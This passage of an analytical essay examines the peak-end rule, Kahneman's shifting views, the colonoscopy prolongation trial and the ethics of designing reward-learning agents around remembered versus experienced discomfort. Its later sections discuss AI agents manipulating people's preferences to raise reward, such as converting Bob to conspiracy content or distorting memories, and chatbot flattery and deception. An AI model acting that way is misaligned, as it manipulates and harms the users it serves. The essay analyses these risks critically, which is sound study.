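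A more radical objection is that there may be nothing to add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* cites Ben Bramble's argument that it makes sense to assess only how well a whole life goes, not how well off someone is at a particular time. Velleman accepts momentary well-being but denies that it accumulates in every creature. On his view, a cow cannot care about sequences of moments, so two bad moments are no worse for it together than each was at the time. Most people would still spare a cow the second bad moment, and they can do so without adding anything up. The same holds for the extra half-minute in the water, because it is bad while it lasts.

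### Kahneman's changes of view

Kahneman's opinion shifted over three decades. According to Broome, when the cold-water results were new, Kahneman could not bring himself to recommend unnecessary pain to get a milder ending. In a 1999 essay on "objective happiness," he measured how well an episode had gone by adding up its moments. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) explored using experience instead of preferences to evaluate public policy, partly because people underestimate how well they will adapt to new circumstances.

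By then Kahneman was also giving more weight to memory, as in his work with Riis. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he adopted a hybrid view in which a theory of well-being must consider both selves, because how people feel as they live and what they want from their lives both matter. Yet he still did not accept the peak-end judgment of a painful procedure, and wrote in the same book that there was "no contest" over which of the two colonoscopy patients had suffered more.

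Daniel Kahneman told *Haaretz* in 2018 that people don't want to be happy in the sense he had been measuring, and that they care much more about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. How people feel during the day can differ sharply from how satisfied they are with their lives. Knabe and colleagues found in 2010 that unemployed people's days felt about as good as those of people with jobs, because the unemployed enjoyed each activity less but spent no time at work. Other research has found that unemployment greatly reduces life satisfaction.

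Kahneman died in 2024. In an essay published later that year, Read notes that Kahneman's thinking on the subject had varied and evolved, and regrets never asking him which value judgment he had in mind.

The change is a reason to doubt that adding up moments gives a complete account of a good life, but it is much weaker evidence for the peak-end rule. Satisfaction with a life is a judgment about work, family and achievements, and a minute of cold water would hardly affect it. People also sometimes want things that aren't good for them, and a satisfying story can be false. If only the story mattered, an agent could help someone just as much by changing what they believed about their past as by improving their life.

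### Correcting some tendencies and keeping others

Because the three tendencies have different justifications, a designer can accept part of the peak-end rule and reject the rest. For example, the agent could maximise a sum of step values in which severe pain counts disproportionately. If a step at −8 is really four times as bad as one at −4, this agent will choose three steps at −4 over one at −8, whereas an agent maximising the plain sum of the ratings would choose the single step at −8. It will still choose Short over Long, because every added step of pain makes the total worse on any scale.

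Deciding how much weight an ending deserves takes more evidence. The designer could add a bonus for a good ending and use side-by-side choices to limit its size. In the running example, the bonus for ending on a cool step instead of a cold one would have to exceed 4 to make Long the better episode. People who see both records almost always choose the shorter trial, so most of them must value an ending that is only milder at less than 4. The same test might support a much larger bonus for a session that ends with a patient walking unaided for the first time.

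## Paternalism in overriding people's judgments and in exploiting them

Even if a judgment is mistaken, a designer needs a further reason to overrule the person who made it. Correction overrules people when it gives them something other than what they chose. Deference can be paternalistic too, because an agent may try to give people a better memory by putting them through discomfort they never agreed to, and doctors have already done something similar to patients.

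### The colonoscopy trial

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports the randomised trial of milder endings mentioned earlier. Staff opened a sealed envelope for each of the 682 patients once the colonoscope had reached its furthest point. For 337 of them, the instructions were to leave the tip in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Staff stayed in position and behaved as usual so that patients would not notice. All the patients had given written consent to take part, but nobody told them which group they were in or whether the extra time had begun.

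| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average length (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Discomfort as rated afterwards (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of several unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The improvement in memory was modest but clear. The evidence that patients became more likely to return is weaker. Over a median of 5.3 years, return rates differed by five percentage points, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and its findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 96%. Most of the gain came from patients who were otherwise unlikely to return,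 of whom 43% returned in the extended group and 32% in the other. The remaining patients returned about equally often in both groups.

The trial also does not show that the extended group suffered more in total. Their procedures were less than a minute longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and their average pain was slightly lower. Still, any discomfort patients felt during the extra time served no immediate medical purpose.

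### A procedure that patients could not refuse

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) applies four standard principles of medical ethics to the question of whether doctors should do this routinely.

Armitage thinks the practice satisfies beneficence, the duty to benefit patients, because people who return for screening are more likely to have diseases caught early. It also seems to satisfy justice, because early treatment is usually cheaper, a few extra minutes cost little, and the groups that currently attend least have the most to gain.

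The argument from beneficence depends on the return rates, which Armitage describes as significantly higher without mentioning that the difference was significant only after adjustment. If the unadjusted difference is real, doctors would have to extend about 20 procedures to gain one return visit, and the other 19 patients would get only a somewhat better memory of the procedure. Some of the return visits would also be unnecessary, since not everyone needs another colonoscopy.

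Respect for autonomy is the main problem. Armitage accepts that doctors need not explain some things, such as why patients should not eat before surgery. But they should explain anything a patient is likely to consider significant, which surely includes extra pain with no immediate clinical benefit. A doctor who hides it acts paternalistically by replacing the patient's judgment of what is best with the doctor's own. Armitage quotes John Stuart Mill's principle that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for exercising power over them against their will.

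The practice is not a nudge either. A nudge steers people towards an option but leaves them free to choose another, and patients cannot decline extra minutes they do not know about. Telling them might solve this problem but could also weaken the effect, much as a placebo may stop working when patients learn what it is.

The principle of non-maleficence, which forbids intentional harm, raises a related difficulty. The expected benefit has to outweigh the harm, but only the patient can say how bad the extra minutes would be, and asking would reveal the plan. Armitage considers whether the doctrine of double effect could excuse the harm. The doctrine allows a doctor to cause a foreseen harm in pursuit of a good result if the harm is not the means to that result, cannot be avoided in achieving it, and is not disproportionate.

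Armitage argues that the doctor does use the prolonged pain as a means. This is doubtful, because the ending improves the memory by being mild, and under the peak-end rule a painless ending would work even better. The discomfort looks more like a side effect of the extra time. Armitage's stronger objection is that many patients return anyway, and doctors have other ways to encourage the rest.

### Whose choice the agent overrules

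A deferring agent that prolonged a stranger's discomfort to leave them with a better memory of it would be doing what the doctors did in the trial. The case is different when a bather has tried both Short and Long and asks for Long, because an agent that provides Long is then following a request. An agent that provided Short instead would be overruling the bather for their own good, which is what Mill objected to.

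How much the request counts as consent depends on what the bather knew. Someone who asks for Long mistakenly believing that it involves less discomfort, as many of the cold-water students may have done, has agreed to a different experience from the one on offer. A bather who knows that Long involves more discomfort consents to it more fully.

Reward learners usually combine labels from many people and train an agent that will serve others. One bather's choice of Long cannot give consent for the next bather, who may be among the third or so who prefer Short. Correcting the labels also generalizes from some people to others, because showing that most people misjudge the trials does not show that a particular bather did.

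If the labeller is only an onlooker, correcting the label does not override the bather's wishes. The onlooker may have good reason to complain that the designer misrepresented their opinion, but has no right to decide how long someone else stays in cold water. The charge of paternalism is therefore strongest when the labeller also has to live with the result.

### Looking for a true preference

A designer might argue that correction does not overrule anyone, because the bather really prefers Short and a quirk of memory has obscured that preference. Economists have used similar reasoning to measure people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent. They treat some choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the error.

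Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach implausibly assumes that each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a shell of psychological quirks. Economists have explained the quirks, but not how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

One of the methods they criticise works much like correcting labels. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risky treatments were inconsistent. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed fitting a psychological model to the answers, with terms for how the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses. The doctor then sets those terms to the values for a perfectly consistent person and uses the result to choose the treatment. Similarly, a correcting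 learner estimates how much weight a labeller gives to the peak, then discards that weight when it sets the agent's goal.

Infante and colleagues object that an inconsistency between two choices does not show which one is mistaken. In one experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while others who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you already own the mug seems a poor reason to double its value, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

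They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, attention, memory and self-control but the same feelings as an ordinary person, Joe. Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. If the reasons for eating each do not settle which is better, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by doing the same. So removing all of Joe's mental limitations would not necessarily uncover a preference that does not depend on where the food is placed.

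A bather with SuperReasoner's abilities would remember both trials accurately and, judging by people's choices between records of discomfort, would probably choose Short. But a perfect memory would not settle the choice between "cold, cool" and "cool, cold", because the bather might like experiences to improve, which involves no false belief about the water. The objection to purification is therefore stronger when a designer tries to remove a preference for good endings than when they try to remove neglect of length.

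Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If energy companies sell the same product at different prices, customers who pay more than necessary have presumably chosen badly. A student who wants the trial with less discomfort but picks the longer one makes a similar mistake. The comparison is imperfect because discomfort, unlike a price, is a feeling, although ratings given in the water at least do not depend on the later judgment. The comparison does not apply to a student who knows that the longer trial hurt more and still wants to repeat it.

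*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purifying preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. It relies on whether a person's attitudes fit together (structural rationality) rather than on how well the person reasons. Someone who chooses less pain when looking at the records but more pain from memory seems to hold conflicting attitudes. This gives the person a reason to reconsider, but coherence alone does not determine which attitude to give up.

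### When psychologists have documented a pattern but not an error

Horter and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by reinterpreting choices only where experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. A designer who applied that limit strictly to peak-end judgments would correct for people's neglect of length, which they themselves tend to reject when they see the records. The designer would not correct the extra weight on endings and intense moments without further evidence of error. Even correcting for length could overrule someone who chose Long knowing it involved more discomfort, so the designer would also need to ask labellers what they believed.

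Horter and colleagues also argue that a language model has less need to inherit the mental shortcuts that help people decide quickly, because it does not face the same limits on time and effort. This is persuasive if the person used the shortcut to estimate something they wanted to know, such as a probability or the total amount of pain. But the argument has little force if the person was saying which experience they would rather have again, since a faster computer cannot answer that more accurately.

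They also cite their own study *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?* (2026), which found that in some circumstances people prefer machines to follow the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording. A person who has worded an instruction badly can usually recognise the intended meaning when someone points it out, but a bather who asks for Long may have no other intention to recognise. The finding therefore supports checking an interpretation with people more than it supports replacing their choices without asking.

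### Choosing one of a person's points of view

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that each person has a single true preference. It models people who evaluate the same event differently in different states of mind, and agents whose actions can change those states. The paper compares eight possible goals for such an agent, three of which are directly relevant to peak-end judgments.

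| Goal | Whose evaluation counts | Nearest counterpart here |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Adding up instant utility |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Deferring to the later judgment |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Correcting a bias |

The final-reward goal only loosely matches deference because, unlike a peak-end score, it adds up the steps, using the values the person gives them at the end.

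Carroll and colleagues list correcting for cognitive biases as an example of privileged reward. They see nothing wrong with this goal if the designer picks an evaluation that leads to good behaviour, but picking one requires a value judgment, even with a better algorithm. They also show that changing the story behind an example can change which evaluation seems legitimate, even when the mathematics stays the same.

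Relying on the person's own evaluations has different risks. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but exposure would turn him into someone who does. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. An agent that adds up Bob's evaluations at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps. If only his final evaluation counts, one step is enough.

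A deferring agent has a similar incentive to influence the judgment rather than improve the experience. It might distract a patient who is forming an opinion of a painful procedure, or give a drug that erases the memory. The toaster owner with amnesia shows that someone can fare very badly and have nothing to complain about afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and deception by chatbots may have a related cause, since developers train chatbots on judgments that people make after seeing the responses.

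Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, had already made the general point in *Human Compatible* (2019). As Carroll and colleagues summarise his argument, an AI system trained simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. A person's later preference about an episode they remember is a future preference of this kind, and the agent can shape it during the episode.

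### Standards that depend on the agent's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences should not be the target of alignment at all, because people construct them from reasons and values, and they can change or conflict across situations. The researchers also doubt that designers can correct for bias by modelling a long list of known biases, because psychologists may have missed important ones. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards.

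The colonoscopy trial shows how this could help. A doctor should not secretly prolong a procedure in ordinary care, because informed consent is already part of the doctor's role. We can see this without knowing which of two procedures the patient truly prefers. A physiotherapist may ask a patient to put up with discomfort to walk better, but not to get the physiotherapist a better review. An exoskeleton could follow the same rule whatever its users' labels implied.

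The approach also gives the bathers a say, along with the onlookers who supplied the labels. But the people who negotiate the standards will still have to decide how much memory and experience should each count. They will have less established practice to start from for newer roles, such as a chatbot that someone talks to every evening.

### Telling people

Disclosure would answer Armitage's main objection, but its effect on the memory is unknown because the trial did not test it. The comparison with placebos may be too pessimistic, because a milder ending also improved people's judgments when they could see a complete list of discomfort ratings. Knowing that a doctor had added the ending on purpose could still change those judgments.

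Patients' choices between records suggest that most would refuse the extra time if told only that it would add discomfort. They might agree if also told that they would probably remember the procedure as less unpleasant. A doctor could ask beforehand for permission to add up to three minutes for this purpose, without saying when the extra time would start. Patients could then refuse, and researchers could test whether the benefit remained after this disclosure.

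In reward learning, the designer could tell labellers that some of their choices will be treated as errors, and could tell users whether the agent aims to reduce their discomfort or improve how they remember the experience. Disclosure to labellers may change how they answer, but this isn't a problem with telling users if the labels have already been collected from other people. Users' consent also matters most.

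### Letting people choose the standard

A designer could go further and ask users which standard the agent should follow. *Distill* (2026), a system for giving instructions to robots, offers a partial model. For each action in a task, it asks whether the user cares about the action itself or only its outcome. If a user only wants a doctor to have some ibuprofen, the robot can ask a nurse to deliver it when the doctor is unavailable. An exoskeleton could similarly ask whether its user cares more about total discomfort during a session or how the session feels in retrospect.

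This treats neither answer as a mistake, and it respects people who disagree with the majority. But the objection by Infante and colleagues applies again, because the choice of standard may depend on how the question is worded or which option is the default. Showing people examples such as Short and Long, with both the live ratings and the later judgments, would at least make clear what they were choosing between.

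A person's answer may also depend on when the agent asks. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. A patient might agree to a longer procedure in advance, want it to stop while it is happening, and be glad afterwards that it continued. None of these answers is obviously authoritative. If the extra time only improves the patient's memory of the procedure, there is a strong case for letting them stop at any point, since their earlier agreement to endure pain is a weak reason to ignore their objection while they are in pain.

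### Acting only where both standards agree

Carroll and colleagues also propose a goal that avoids choosing between a person's points of view. The agent may act only if each of the person's possible evaluations rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, it picks one for which no other passing plan is better by one evaluation without being worse by another.

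The bather's total discomfort and peak-end score can serve as the two evaluations. Suppose that Short is what happens if the agent does nothing.

| Plan | Sum | Peak-end score | At least as good as Short on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (cold, cold) | −16 | −8 | Default |
| Long (cold, cold, cool) | −20 | −6 | No |
| Cold, cold, dry | −16 | −4 | Yes |
| Cold, cool | −12 | −6 | Yes |

The agent rejects Long because of the added discomfort. It can still improve the ending by adding a painless dry step or by warming the water in the second step. The method does not rank these two plans, because warming the water gives the better sum and the dry step gives the better score.

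Doctors have similar options. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest taking special care to be gentle at the end of an unpleasant procedure, which need not lengthen it. Doctors could also reduce the worst pain, which would improve both the experience and the memory of it. Armitage leaves the ethics of that option for further analysis, but notes evidence that it may improve the memory more than a better ending would. Doctors would also have no obvious reason to keep it secret.

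The main weakness of the method, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, is that inaction may be the only plan that passes. If Short and Long are the only options, the agent keeps whichever one is the default. With Long as the default, it would not take the bather's hand out early, because that would lower the peak-end score from −6 to −8. In a colonoscopy, the natural default is to stop when the examination is complete. Conversations with a chatbot often have no such stopping point, so the designer would have to choose one, and that choice could determine how long the user stays.
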